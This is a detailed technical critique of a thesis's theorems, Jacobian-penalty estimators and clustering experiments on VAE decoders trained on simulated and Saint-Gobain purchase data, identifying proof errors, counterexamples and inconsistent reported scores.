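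El Bouchattaoui's Theorem 5.2 is meant to extend the work of Soltanolkotabi and Candés from fixed data to the gradients of a decoder. It assumes that the latents are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with a spread of about $K$. It also assumes that the second derivatives of every output are bounded by a number $L$, and that the gradients have length one and lie in $M$ fixed subspaces. Subspace $S_m$ has dimension $d_m$ and contains $n_m$ gradients. The condition on the subspaces is

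$$\max_{k\ne m}\ \operatorname{aff}(S_k,S_m)\sqrt{\log(n_k+1)}\ \le\ \Lambda_1 K L\sqrt{\log n_m}\quad\text{for every } m,$$

where $\Lambda_1$ is a universal constant. The conclusion is that there are no false links, with a probability of at least

$$1-\sum_{m} n_m \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\Lambda_2^2\log n_m}{2d_m}\Big)-\sum_{m}\frac{2(M-1)}{\sqrt{n_m+1}}.$$

(In the main text of the thesis, the last sum has a plus sign. The proof gives a minus sign.)

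The proof tries to show that the in-radius is probably large and the incoherence probably small. For the in-radius, El Bouchattaoui first argues that it stays close to its mean as the latents vary. This is sound for normally distributed latents, though not for all sub-Gaussian ones. The next step is an upper bound on the mean,

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \le \Lambda_1 K L\sqrt{\frac{\log d_x}{d_z}}.$$

The proof then treats the right-hand side as a lower bound and concludes that the in-radius is probably at least about that large. This does not follow, because a mean that is at most 0.5 could still be 0.01.

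The upper bound is also false. A decoder with the four outputs $z_1, z_1, z_2, z_2$ is a counterexample. It is linear, so its second derivatives are zero and $L$ can be zero, in which case the bound would force the mean in-radius to be zero. But the convex shape is a square with corners at distance 1 from its centre, so its in-radius is 0.707 at every latent point. The proof wrongly uses a result about how much a random quantity varies as if it limited the quantity itself. This decoder's gradients don't vary, but they have length one.

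These errors reverse the role of smoothness. The product $KL$ is on the right-hand side of the inequality, which limits how close the subspaces may be. A larger $L$ therefore permits more overlap, so a more sharply curved decoder would be easier to analyse. El Bouchattaoui concludes instead that a smoother decoder or more concentrated latents would "relax the incoherence requirement" by reducing the right-hand side, but this reduction makes the requirement stricter.

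We can also show that the theorem itself is false unless its constants make the probability bound useless. $L$ only has to be an upper bound on the second derivatives, so any larger number is also valid. For a linear decoder, any positive $L$ is valid, and a large enough $L$ satisfies the condition for any subspaces. The probability bound contains neither $K$ nor $L$, so choosing a larger $L$ doesn't change it. If we add thousands more outputs to each of groups A and B from above, with the new gradients in group A all within five degrees of $z_1$, the theorem implies that false links are unlikely, but $f_3$ is certain to have one.

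The incoherence step has a different problem. The proof assumes that the gradients in each subspace and the dual direction all point in independent, uniformly random directions. Soltanolkotabi and Candès make a similar assumption about their data points, but El Bouchattaoui presents the theorem as replacing that assumption with the randomness of the latents. All of a decoder's gradients are functions of the same latent point, so they are not independent, and nothing makes their directions uniform. In a linear decoder, the gradients are constant, so they are not random.

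It is also unclear what the probability refers to. The problem in the theorem requires one matrix $C$ to rebuild the gradients at almost every latent point. Its solution does not depend on a random draw, so whether there are false links for a given decoder is not random.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would guarantee little for a catalogue of realistic size. The retail data in the thesis have 2,521 products. With two equal groups, the last sum is about 0.11, so the guaranteed probability is at most 89%. With five or more groups, however the products are divided, the sum exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With ten equal groups, each would need about 13 million products for the guaranteed probability to reach 95%.

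The other sum is no better, because adding more outputs to a group makes the bound worse if $d_m$ is above $\Lambda_2^2/2$. This limitation comes from the proof, since perpendicular groups never produce false links, whatever their dimension. El Bouchattaoui instead interprets it as "an inherent identifiability barrier" for high-dimensional groups. For exact shared-parent groups, the much older result on independent subspaces guarantees correct recovery, while this theorem gives at best a probability.

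### The theorem for overlapping groups

Theorem 5.3 concerns the overlapping groups, which contain one group of outputs for each latent. It uses a measure of how strongly each latent affects the outputs as a whole,

$$m_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\Big)^2\Big],$$

and makes five assumptions in addition to sub-Gaussian latents and a smooth decoder:

| Assumption | Meaning |
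|---|---|
| Sparsity | Each output depends on at most $s$ latents. |
| Incoherence | For any two latents $j$ and $k$, the expected dot product of their rows in the Jacobian is at most $\eta\sqrt{m_j m_k}$ in absolute value, with $\eta<1$. |
| Dominance | For each output, the average absolute derivative with respect to one latent is at least $1-\delta$ times the typical length of the gradient, with $\delta$ small. |
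| Group size | Every latent affects at least $\gamma$ outputs, where $\gamma$ grows at least as fast as $\log d_x$. |
| Restricted eigenvalue | No combination of at most $s$ latents has almost no effect on the outputs. |

Let $R = KL\sqrt{d_x\log(d_x^2/\varepsilon)}$ be the noise term. The theorem claims that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, two outputs in the group of latent $j$ have an affinity of at least

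$$(1-\delta-\eta)\,m_j - C_3R,$$

while an output in the group of latent $j$ and an output in the group of a different latent $k$ have an affinity of at most

$$\eta\sqrt{m_j m_k} + C_3R.$$

If the gap between these is large enough, an overlapping clustering method should recover the groups with error of order $\delta + \eta/\gamma + R/\min_j m_j$.

El Bouchattaoui proposes two such methods. One is symmetric nonnegative matrix factorisation (SymNMF), described earlier, which gives each output a degree of membership in each group. The other is SAAC, from *A Spectral Algorithm with Additive Clustering for the Recovery of Overlapping Communities* (2015). Like ordinary spectral clustering, SAAC starts by using eigenvectors to give each output a list of coordinates. It then looks for one prototype per group, so that each output's coordinates are close to the sum of its groups' prototypes. If sealant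 belongs to the roofing and bathroom groups, its coordinates should be close to the roofing prototype plus the bathroom prototype.

The theorem can only hold for groups that do not overlap, because otherwise its bounds contradict each other. For example, suppose tiles depend on the roofing latent, and sealant depends on both the roofing and bathroom latents. Their affinity must be high because both products are in the roofing group, but it must also be low because sealant is in the bathroom group and tiles are in a different one. The affinity can't satisfy both bounds when the gap between them is large enough for the clustering step.

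The dominance assumption already excludes the most interesting overlaps. If an output depends equally on two latents, each derivative is 0.71 times the length of the gradient, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.29, or at least 0.42 for three latents. When $\delta$ is 0.05, nearly all of the output's gradient lies along one latent, which is close to the single-parent assumption that El Bouchattaoui set out to relax.

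The high affinity that the theorem guarantees within groups is also impossible in the simplest case. Suppose three outputs all equal $z_1$. The decoder is linear, so the noise term is zero, and we can set $\delta$ and $\eta$ to zero. Since $m_1 = 3$, the theorem implies that every pair has an affinity of at least 3. But each output needs a total weight of at most 1 to copy the other two, however the solver divides it, so the average affinity is at most 0.5. With more identical outputs, each pair's share of the weight gets smaller and the theorem's bound gets larger.

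Two mistakes in the proof cause this. First, it computes each coefficient by regressing one output's gradient on only one other gradient in the group. Every coefficient is then near 1, so summing the other gradients with these coefficients would give several times the original gradient. Second, the proof multiplies the lower bound by $m_j$ without rescaling the affinity.

El Bouchattaoui uses the restricted eigenvalue assumption to guarantee a unique solution, but the same example shows that it doesn't guarantee one. The three identical outputs satisfy the assumption, yet any division of the weight between the two copies is equally good. The assumption concerns a matrix with one row and column per latent, but uniqueness depends on the relations between outputs.

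The noise term causes further trouble at realistic sizes. With 2,521 outputs, $KL=1$ and a failure probability of 5%, we get

$$R = \sqrt{2521\times\log(2521^2/0.05)} \approx 217.$$

If the expected squared length of each gradient is 1, the strengths $m_j$ add up to 2,521. Their average exceeds 217 only if there are fewer than 12 latents. The constant $C_3$ in the theorem is at least 4, and including it allows at most two latents.

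The proof needs even more than this, because El Bouchattaoui shows that the eigenvectors are accurate by adding up the errors across a row of the affinity matrix, which multiplies the noise by another factor of $d_x$. The final error rate leaves out this factor. If we include it, the argument fails for these 2,521 outputs unless $KL$ is below about 0.0006, even with a single latent.

The theorem's prescribed $\lambda$ can also be too large. The proof uses the version of the objective in which $\lambda$ multiplies the $\ell_1$ norm. With gradients of length one, this makes every coefficient zero once $\lambda$ reaches 2. In the example above, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of at least 434, so every entry of the affinity matrix would be zero.

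Finally, the clustering step in the proof does not produce overlapping groups. For SAAC, El Bouchattaoui assigns each output to the nearest single prototype, which discards the sums of prototypes that let the original algorithm handle overlaps. For SymNMF, El Bouchattaoui keeps only the largest membership unless there is a near tie. If sealant had memberships of 1 in roofing and 0.9 in bathrooms, it would be placed only in the roofing group. The error rate in the theorem also applies to the minimum error over all groups, so it covers only the group that the method recovers best. In the proof, El Bouchattaoui claims the same rate for the maximum error.

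Results from research on networks do not fill these gaps. SAAC is designed for a random graph model in which overlapping communities determine the probability of a link, while a lasso picks links to rebuild one gradient with the lowest possible penalty on the coefficients. *Detecting Overlapping Communities in Networks Using Spectral Methods* (Zhang, Levina and Zhu, 2014) proves that a related method is consistent if the network isn't too sparse and the overlaps aren't too large. With ten latents, ten gradients are enough to rebuild any other, so the average number of links per output need not grow with the catalogue, and the graph may well be too sparse for such results to apply.

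### What a repaired guarantee would need

For disjoint groups with exact zeros, only connectivity remains to be guaranteed. One remedy is to merge outputs with identical gradients before solving the $\ell_1$ problem. The six twins then become three outputs, which link up correctly. Merging should be enough for groups whose gradients span two or three dimensions, by Nasihatkon and Hartley's result. Groups whose gradients span more dimensions would also need a further step like that of Wang, Wang and Singh, or a penalty such as the elastic net that spreads the links more widely.

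Trained decoders have small derivatives instead of exact zeros, so a useful theorem also has to allow for noise. *Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2014) proves that a modified version of sparse subspace clustering can recover subspaces from noisy data, with weak requirements on their orientation and the number of samples in each. This result is a natural starting point, but the errors in a Jacobian come from the same network as the gradients, unlike random measurement noise, and may follow a pattern, for example if every product responds slightly to the size of the firm.

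Smoothness could then serve the purpose El Bouchattaoui intended. If the subspaces are fixed and $L$ now limits how fast the normalised gradients turn as the latents change, the in-radius can fall by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The incoherence never exceeds the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the subspaces, which stays the same. If the smallest in-radius at one latent point is 0.38 and the smallest angle is 80 degrees, the margin between the in-radius and the cosine is about 0.21. With $L=0.1$, solving the problem separately at each point gives no false links within a distance of about 2 from that latent point. A smoother decoder would extend the guarantee to a larger region. Using a single matrix $C$ for all points would still require the stronger assumption that the linear relations between gradients stay constant.

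A theorem for overlapping groups would have to be about an output's total weight on each group, because the weight on any one pair shrinks as the group grows. It would also need an assumption that fixes the latents, because changing them can change the overlapping groups without affecting the exact, unnormalised coefficients.

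## Estimating and computing the Jacobian penalty

When El Bouchattaoui adds self-expression to training, each step needs the rebuilding error

$$\|J - JC\|_F^2 = \|J(I-C)\|_F^2$$

for the current decoder. Ordinary backpropagation finds the gradient of one number per backward pass, so the full Jacobian for the 2,521 retail products takes 2,521 passes at each latent point. A random estimate takes only a few.

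### Random probes

The estimate starts from a random vector $e$, called a probe, with one entry per output. The entries have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, so $\mathbb{E}[ee^{\top}] = I$. The next step is to compute $w = (I-C)e$, hold it constant and backpropagate the single number

$$\sum_j w_j f_j(z).$$

Its gradient with respect to the latents is $Jw = J(I-C)e$, and the squared length of this vector is the estimate.

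To see why this works, let $R = J(I-C)$, so that column $R_j$ is the error in rebuilding gradient $j$. Then

$$\|Re\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} e_i e_j\, R_i^{\top}R_j .$$

The product $e_ie_j$ averages 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so only the squared lengths of the columns remain, and they add up to $\|R\|_F^2$. This is Hutchinson's trace estimator from 1989. *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) derives it in the same way and applies it to another penalty on a Jacobian. Averaging over $S$ probes reduces the noise:

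$$\|J(I-C)\|_F^2 \approx \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\|J(I-C)e_s\|^2 .$$

The formula in the thesis leaves out the $1/S$, so four probes make the penalty four times too large. It also uses $C^{\top}e$ instead of $Ce$, which would be right if each row of $C$ held the weights for one output. Either convention gives the same affinity matrix, but mixing them gives wrong answers. For the seven-output decoder with the work gloves, the exact coefficients have a rebuilding error of 0, but the formula with $C^{\top}$ gives 6.

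The estimate from a single probe is noisy. For the six-output decoder with all coefficients at zero, the true error is 8. A probe of random $+1$s and $-1$s gives 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16, with a standard deviation of 4. With normally distributed entries, which El Bouchattaoui uses, the standard deviation is 6.3. Averaging four probes halves both standard deviations. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) uses one $\pm1$ probe per training step for speed, despite the "considerable variance". *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) found that one or three probes gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian size as the exact penalty for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

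Those results are for penalties on the size of the Jacobian. Here the estimate also has to train about 6.4 million coefficients, which is harder. The exact derivative of the error with respect to $C_{kj}$ is $-2\,g_k^{\top}R_j$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of output $k$. The one-probe version is

$$-2\,e_j\, g_k^{\top}\sum_i e_i R_i ,$$

which adds a random term for each of the other 2,520 outputs. If these terms are similar in size, the noise is about 50 times the signal with one probe and 25 times with four. Training can average this out over many steps, but slowly.

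### Counting the passes

El Bouchattaoui uses one latent sample and four probes, and counts this as five units of work instead of 2,521. The reported speed-up of about 504 is the ratio of these counts, not a measured time. The count adds samples and probes together, but each probe needs a backward pass at every sample. Ten samples and four probes would count as 14 units of work but take 40 backward passes.

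The comparison is also with a slow way of computing a decoder's Jacobian, reverse mode (backpropagation). *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains that the computation in reverse mode grows with the number of outputs. Forward mode needs only one pass per latent and gives the exact Jacobian, with no noise in the coefficients' derivatives. The thesis doesn't give the number of latents for the retail data, so we can't tell how much computation the probes save compared with forward mode.

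The probe can also be a random direction $v$ among the latents. One forward-mode pass then gives $J^{\top}v$, and the squared length of $(I-C)^{\top}J^{\top}v$ is another unbiased estimate of the error. Using each latent axis in turn as $v$ and adding the squared lengths gives the exact error. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses probes on the output side because a backward pass can reuse the forward pass already done in training. Its networks are classifiers, though, which usually have many inputs and few outputs.

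*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) avoids derivatives altogether by comparing a network's outputs at two nearby points. For self-expression, this becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(I-C)^{\top}\big(f(z+\sigma v)-f(z)\big)\big\|^2,$$

with $v$ standard normal and $\sigma$ small. It measures how much the residuals change over a short distance.

All these estimates rely on the error being a sum of squares, so they don't work for a penalty on the absolute values of a Jacobian's entries, which requires the entries themselves. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty on the connections between the features before a layer of a language model and the features after it. With 32,000 features in each set and 1,000 words or word pieces in a batch, the Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only 32 features in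 each set are active at a time, so a 32 by 32 table is enough, and a formula derived by hand gives it in three matrix multiplications.

### Which latent points to use

El Bouchattaoui's theory averages the error over the prior, the distribution $p(z)$ in the VAE's training objective. Training instead draws latent points from the encoder's distribution for each real customer. One could also use only the encoder's mean for each customer.

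The choice between sampling latents from the prior and from the encoder matters because the decoder is trained only near latent points that encode customers. If every firm with a lot of roofing work also has a lot of bathroom work, a prior with independent latents will still produce firms with only roofing work, and the decoder's derivatives at those points are extrapolations. The encoder's samples are better for describing how the network behaves on actual customers.

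The next decision is whether to average the errors or the Jacobians. The thesis's main objective averages the errors, but its section on computation averages the Jacobian over each customer's latent samples first. With $\bar J = \mathbb{E}[J]$, the two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\|J(I-C)\|_F^2 = \|\bar J(I-C)\|_F^2 + \mathbb{E}\|(J-\bar J)(I-C)\|_F^2 .$$

Averaging the Jacobians first drops the last term, because derivatives of opposite sign cancel (as they do for $z_1^2$). For example, the outputs $z_1$ and $z_1+z_1z_2$ have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1+z_2,\ z_1)$. If the latents are independent and standard normal, both gradients average to $(1,0)$. The second output then appears not to depend on $z_2$, and the first gradient with a coefficient of 1 appears to reproduce the second exactly, although the average squared error is 2.

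This cancellation is limited if the average covers only one customer's samples, which are usually close together. It is much worse if an analyst averages over all customers before clustering. El Bouchattaoui's experiments use one sample per customer, so there is nothing to average and the penalty does estimate the average error.

*MOSAIC* raises a broader objection to penalising the Jacobian of an ordinary decoder. It argues that a derivative is local, so averaging its absolute value over a dataset "may mask or fabricate" links. For example, suppose the derivative of tap sales with respect to roofing work is 1 for 5% of customers and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.1 masks the link.

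Whether averaging can also produce false links depends on how a link is defined. If a derivative is zero everywhere, so is its average absolute value. But MOSAIC counts only the effect a latent has by itself, after averaging over the others. By that definition, $z_1z_2$ depends on neither latent, yet each of its derivatives has an average absolute value of about 0.8, which would be a false link for MOSAIC but a real one under El Bouchattaoui's definition.

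Another way to prevent cancellation is to average products of derivatives. *Learning gradients on manifolds* (2010) describes a method that averages $gg^{\top}$ over data points, where $g$ is the gradient of one function. Since $g$ and $-g$ give the same product, opposite signs don't cancel. For a decoder, this gives each output a small matrix whose diagonal shows how strongly the output responds to each latent. But the matrix $G = \mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]$, which determines the average error, multiplies the gradients of different outputs, and those products can still cancel.

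### Three bounds on the loss

El Bouchattaoui gives three bounds on how far the computed loss can be from the ideal one. The first, Proposition 5.2, concerns the mismatch between the encoder's overall distribution of latents $q$ and the prior $p$. With gradients of length one, the argument gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]\big| \le d_x\,(1+\|C\|_{\mathrm{op}})^2\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)},$$

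where $\ell$ is the squared rebuilding error and $\|C\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which $C$ can stretch a vector. The thesis has $\sqrt{d_x}\,(1+\|C\|_{\mathrm{op}})$ in front of the root, which bounds the error before squaring. For 2,521 outputs and $\|C\|_{\mathrm{op}}=1$, the correct factor is about 100 times larger. The bound is also uninformative once the divergence reaches 2, because the root is then at least 1.

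Theorem 5.4 concerns finite data. For a fixed decoder and $N$ independent data points, the average loss is supposed to differ from its expected value by at most

$$8bM^2\sqrt{\frac{2d_z\log d_x}{N}}+\frac{M^2}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, for every $C$ whose absolute entries sum to at most $b$. Here $M$ is the largest Frobenius norm of the averaged Jacobian. The proof in the appendix ends with different constants and without $d_z$. More seriously, the loss grows with the square of the coefficients but the bound grows only in proportion to $b$, so it can't hold for large $b$.

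The $\log d_x$ does not show that the bound suits large catalogues, although El Bouchattaoui reads it that way. $M^2$ can be as large as $d_x$, and rebuilding every unit-length gradient exactly requires $b$ to be at least $d_x$. With 2,521 outputs, even the appendix's version of the bound needs more than six billion data points before its first term falls below the loss of rebuilding nothing.

A simpler argument does better. If $c_j$ is column $j$ of $C$ and hats mark averages over the data, then

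$$|\hat\ell_j-\ell_j| \le (1+\|c_j\|_1)^2\,\max_{i,k}|\hat G_{ik}-G_{ik}| .$$

With unit-length gradients and 100,000 independent points, the largest error in $\hat G$ is below 0.02 with 95% probability. If $\|c_j\|_1=2$, the loss for output $j$ is then off by at most 0.17, compared with a loss of 1 for rebuilding nothing. This also assumes that the points were not used to train the decoder.

The third bound, Proposition 5.3, allows for noise of size $\varepsilon$ in the Jacobian. Once we restore a factor that the proof drops, the change in the loss is at most

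$$(1+\|C\|_{\mathrm{op}})^2\big(2\sqrt{d_x}\,B\varepsilon+B^2\varepsilon^2\big),$$

where $B$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d_zd_x}$. With ten latents, 2,521 outputs, $\|C\|_{\mathrm{op}}=1$ and a constant of 1 in $B$, noise of 0.01 permits a change of about 0.28 per output. The proposition assumes independent noise for each output. El Bouchattaoui suggests that the noise may come from the encoder's sampling, but a different latent sample changes all the gradients together.

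All three results bound the loss, but an accurate loss does not guarantee correct groups. In the decoder with the work gloves, for example, two solutions with zero error link output 2 to different products.

### Normalised gradients and kinks

The theory assumes gradients of length one, but a backward pass through $\sum_j w_jf_j$ uses them at their original lengths. To normalise them, we would have to divide each $w_j$ by the length of gradient $j$, and we can't get those lengths from the probe. We can get them from forward mode, which gives the whole Jacobian.

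Near-zero gradients need separate treatment. One option is to replace $g$ with $g/\sqrt{\|g\|^2+\tau^2}$. With $\tau=0.01$, a gradient of length 1 hardly changes, while one of length 0.001 grows only to about 0.1, so very weak responses have little influence on the groups.

Many networks use $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\max(0,a)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If $z_1$ is a standard normal latent, the gradient of an output $\max(0,z_1)$ is zero whenever $z_1<0$, which is half the time, so an analyst needs several latent points to find the output's group. El Bouchattaoui's simulations use LeakyReLU, which replaces the zero slope with a small positive one, though the slope still jumps at zero.

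The Jacobian penalty can still be computed for a ReLU network, because a randomly drawn latent point almost never lands on a kink. But El Bouchattaoui's theorems on recovering groups require every output to have bounded second derivatives, and kinks violate this assumption. Smooth functions can replace ReLU, but the more closely they approximate it, the larger their second derivatives become.

Kinks also limit how the penalty can train the network. Between kinks, the slopes of a ReLU network don't change with its biases, the constants added inside each unit. The exact penalty therefore has zero derivative with respect to the biases at almost every point, so its gradient provides no direct signal for moving the kinks.

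### Measuring structure and imposing it

An analyst can apply self-expression to a finished network or add it to training. In a finished network the decoder stays fixed, so the coefficients describe structure that the network already has. With ten latents and 10,000 customers, 100,000 forward-mode passes give every Jacobian exactly. The analyst can then normalise the gradients, average $J^{\top}J$ to get $\hat G$, and solve the lasso for any number of $\lambda$ values without running the decoder again.

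When the penalty is part of training, as El Bouchattaoui proposes, the decoder is trained together with $C$ and can lower the penalty by changing how its outputs respond to the latents. If roof windows are the only product that responds to some latent, the other products' gradients cannot reconstruct that response. The penalty then pushes the decoder to weaken the response or to make other products respond too, even if the data support neither change. Groups found after such training are therefore partly due to the penalty.

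Farnik and colleagues show one way to separate the two effects. They applied their Jacobian penalty to a trained language model and to a copy with its weights reset to random values, keeping each model fixed and changing only the features. The penalty produced a much sparser Jacobian for the trained model than for the copy, which suggests that part of the structure came from the model's training.

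El Bouchattaoui's penalty changes the decoder itself, so the equivalent control would randomise the data. An analyst could shuffle each product's purchases among customers separately, which destroys any shared cause, and train with the same penalty. Any groups that still appeared would come from the penalty or from chance. El Bouchattaoui reports neither this control nor a second useful comparison, which would train on the real data without the penalty and cluster the finished decoder's gradients.

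## What the experiments found

El Bouchattaoui tested the method on simulated data and on Saint-Gobain's purchase records. Both tests compare the method's groups with labels the method never received, such as product categories. The groups match the labels much better than random groups do, but the tests include no other baseline, so they don't show whether a simpler method would do as well.

### Scoring groups against labels

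The scores come from *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007). A grouping is homogeneous if each group contains outputs with only one label, and complete if all outputs with the same label are in the same group.

Both measures use entropy. The entropy of the labels is $H(L) = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$, where $p_l$ is the share of outputs with label $l$. It is higher when the label of a randomly chosen output is harder to predict. The entropy of the groups, $H(G)$, has the same formula. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing an output's group reduces the entropy of its label. Then

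$$\text{homogeneity} = \frac{I}{H(L)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{I}{H(G)}, \qquad \text{NMI} = \frac{2I}{H(L)+H(G)}.$$

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is the harmonic mean of the other two. For the six-output decoder, with its two blocks as the labels, the scores are:

| Groups found | Homogeneity | Completeness | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5\}$, $\{6\}$ | 1 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
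| Each output alone | 1 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| All six together | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Putting each output in its own group scores 0.56 on normalized mutual information, even though it reveals nothing about the blocks. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) shows that this bias towards too many groups can change which algorithm appears best.

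They also point out that random labels score above zero on average. Mutual information is never negative, so chance matches can only raise it. For 2,521 products with 100 equally common labels, random assignment to 100 equal groups gives an NMI of about 0.33. With 300 groups, it rises to about 0.49. A fair random baseline therefore needs as many groups as the method found, but El Bouchattaoui's random labels follow the frequencies of the true labels instead.

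### Simulated groups with one latent each

The network in the simulations is LEAP, a VAE for time series introduced in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021). Its latents influence one another with a delay. Besides an encoder and a decoder, LEAP has a network that computes the random noise that entered at each step from the current and past latents. Training pushes these noise terms to be independent of one another. In one of the paper's tests, with eight latents, the average correlation between the true and recovered latents was 0.98, compared with 0.45 for a VAE that ignores time.

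El Bouchattaoui simulates latents that depend on the sines of their own past values, plus noise. Each output is then assigned to a group, with at least two outputs per group. The method recovers most of this grouping:

| | Homogeneity | Completeness | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP with self-expression | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| Random labels | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.07 |

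This is a success for a trained network, whose derivatives are never exactly zero. However, the algorithm that generates the groups gives each output exactly one latent, so the data satisfy single-parent decoding, the assumption that El Bouchattaoui set out to relax. All the gradients in a group lie on one line, so the test does not include the planes or larger subspaces that motivate subspace clustering.

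The thesis's description of the simulation also can't be entirely right. It says that after latents are assigned to outputs, the data pass through a fully connected network with random weights. Every output of such a network generally depends on every latent, so the shared-parent rule would put all the outputs in one group. The network also draws the weights for every output in the same way, so output 7 has no particular connection to the seventh input. The true labels would then be unrelated to the data, and no method could beat random labels on average. Since the method scored 0.84, the experiment probably used something else, such as a small separate network for each output.

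LEAP is not guaranteed to find the right latents in this simulation. Yao and colleagues prove identifiability in two cases, one where the noise distribution changes between known periods or conditions and one where the latents depend linearly on their past values. El Bouchattaoui's simulation fits neither case because its dynamics are nonlinear and its noise distribution never changes. Both theorems also assume that the latents determine the outputs exactly, but the simulation adds noise to the outputs. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) gives weaker requirements for identifiability and treats changing conditions as helpful but not required, so it might suit this simulation better.

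Self-expression can separate two groups even if LEAP has mixed their latents, because an invertible linear mixture preserves the linear relations between gradients. The shared-parent rule would merge the two groups. The thesis doesn't report how well LEAP recovered the latents, so we can't tell whether the experiment tested this advantage of self-expression.

### Simulated groups that overlap

El Bouchattaoui compares SymNMF and SAAC, the two clustering methods that let an output belong to several groups. A parameter $\alpha$ is meant to control the amount of overlap. The experiment uses a version of NMI for overlapping groups and the Omega index, which measures how often a pair of outputs shares the same number of groups in both groupings. The Omega index is corrected for chance, so random groups score close to zero.

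| $\alpha$ | Overlapping NMI: SymNMF | SAAC | Random | Omega: SymNMF | SAAC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

A third measure, the F1 score, averages how accurately each method assigns outputs to groups. It falls from 0.75 to 0.60 for SymNMF and from 0.70 to 0.57 for SAAC, while random groups score between 0.11 and 0.14. SymNMF does better on every measure, but usually by no more than the reported variation in the scores, so the results don't clearly show which method is better.

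El Bouchattaoui attributes the decline to greater overlap. But the thesis cites the same generating algorithm as for the disjoint groups, and that algorithm gives each output only one latent. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one, only to decide how many outputs each group gets. Changing the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ would therefore change the group sizes without creating overlap. A small $\alpha$ would put most outputs in a few large groups, and a larger one would make the sizes more even. The decline could then be an effect of group size.

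The experiment may have used code that differs from the printed algorithm. For example, drawing each output's weights on the latents from a Dirichlet distribution would create overlap that grows with $\alpha$. If the experiment did something like this, the scores would be decent evidence that the affinity matrix contains some information about overlapping groups. If it ran the algorithm as printed, the scores are not evidence about overlap.

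### Saint-Gobain purchases

Saint-Gobain sorts its products into a hierarchy. A walk-in shower enclosure, for instance, belongs to the sub-category of shower cabins and screens, which is part of a category for baths, showers and toilets. That category belongs in turn to a specialty called sanitary ware. El Bouchattaoui scores the groups against the labels at each level. The last column below is the share of the gap between random labels and a perfect score that the method closes:

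| Labels | Homogeneity | Completeness | NMI | NMI of random labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-categories | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Categories | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 22% |
| Specialties | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 33% |

The score of 0.65 for sub-categories is the most encouraging result in the chapter. It probably isn't explained by the method finding too many groups. The ratio of homogeneity to completeness equals $H(G)/H(L)$, which is 0.94 here, so the groups have slightly lower entropy than the sub-categories. With many more groups than sub-categories, the groups' entropy would usually be higher.

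However, the NMI of 0.39 for categories is wrong. The harmonic mean of homogeneity (0.55) and completeness (0.46) is 0.50. Averaging over several runs can't explain the difference, since homogeneity and completeness vary by only 0.02 or 0.03. An NMI of 0.39 would require a homogeneity of 0.34 or a completeness of 0.30. If 0.50 is the correct value, the method closes 36% of the gap, and the score falls steadily from sub-categories to specialties.

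The three rows also can't all describe the same groups. If they did, $H(G)$ would be the same in each row, and the label entropies would be 1.06, 0.84 and 1.05 times $H(G)$. But each specialty is made up of whole categories, so the specialties can't have higher entropy than the categories. El Bouchattaoui may have clustered the products separately for each level, perhaps choosing the number of groups to match the labels. An analyst with an unlabelled catalogue couldn't do that.

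The thesis is also unclear about what each output represents. It states that each entry of the purchase vector stands for a sub-category, but the formula that follows has one entry per product. If the entries were sub-categories, each sub-category label would belong to exactly one output, so no label could be split between groups and completeness would be exactly 1. The reported completeness is 0.68, so the entries are probably individual products.

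The thesis reports a variation of ±0.06 in the NMI for sub-categories when labels are assigned at random. With 2,521 products, the score should vary by less than about 0.01 between draws, because chance matches average out over so many products. Variation as large as ±0.06 would be typical of a few dozen outputs, so the scoring may have covered only a small part of the catalogue. The account of the experiments doesn't include enough detail to confirm this, and it omits the number of latents, the number of groups, the value of $\lambda$ and the number of runs.

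Even a perfect score would not prove that the groups reflect shared causes. El Bouchattaoui gives the example of a customer who buys plasterboard, then screws and glue, for one renovation. A model that correctly traced all three to the same latent would score lower if the catalogue listed them in different categories. Two products can also share a label because the company buys them from similar suppliers. El Bouchattaoui acknowledges that companies often design these labels for administration or marketing, and suggests adding expert judgement and tests of whether the groups improve later predictions.

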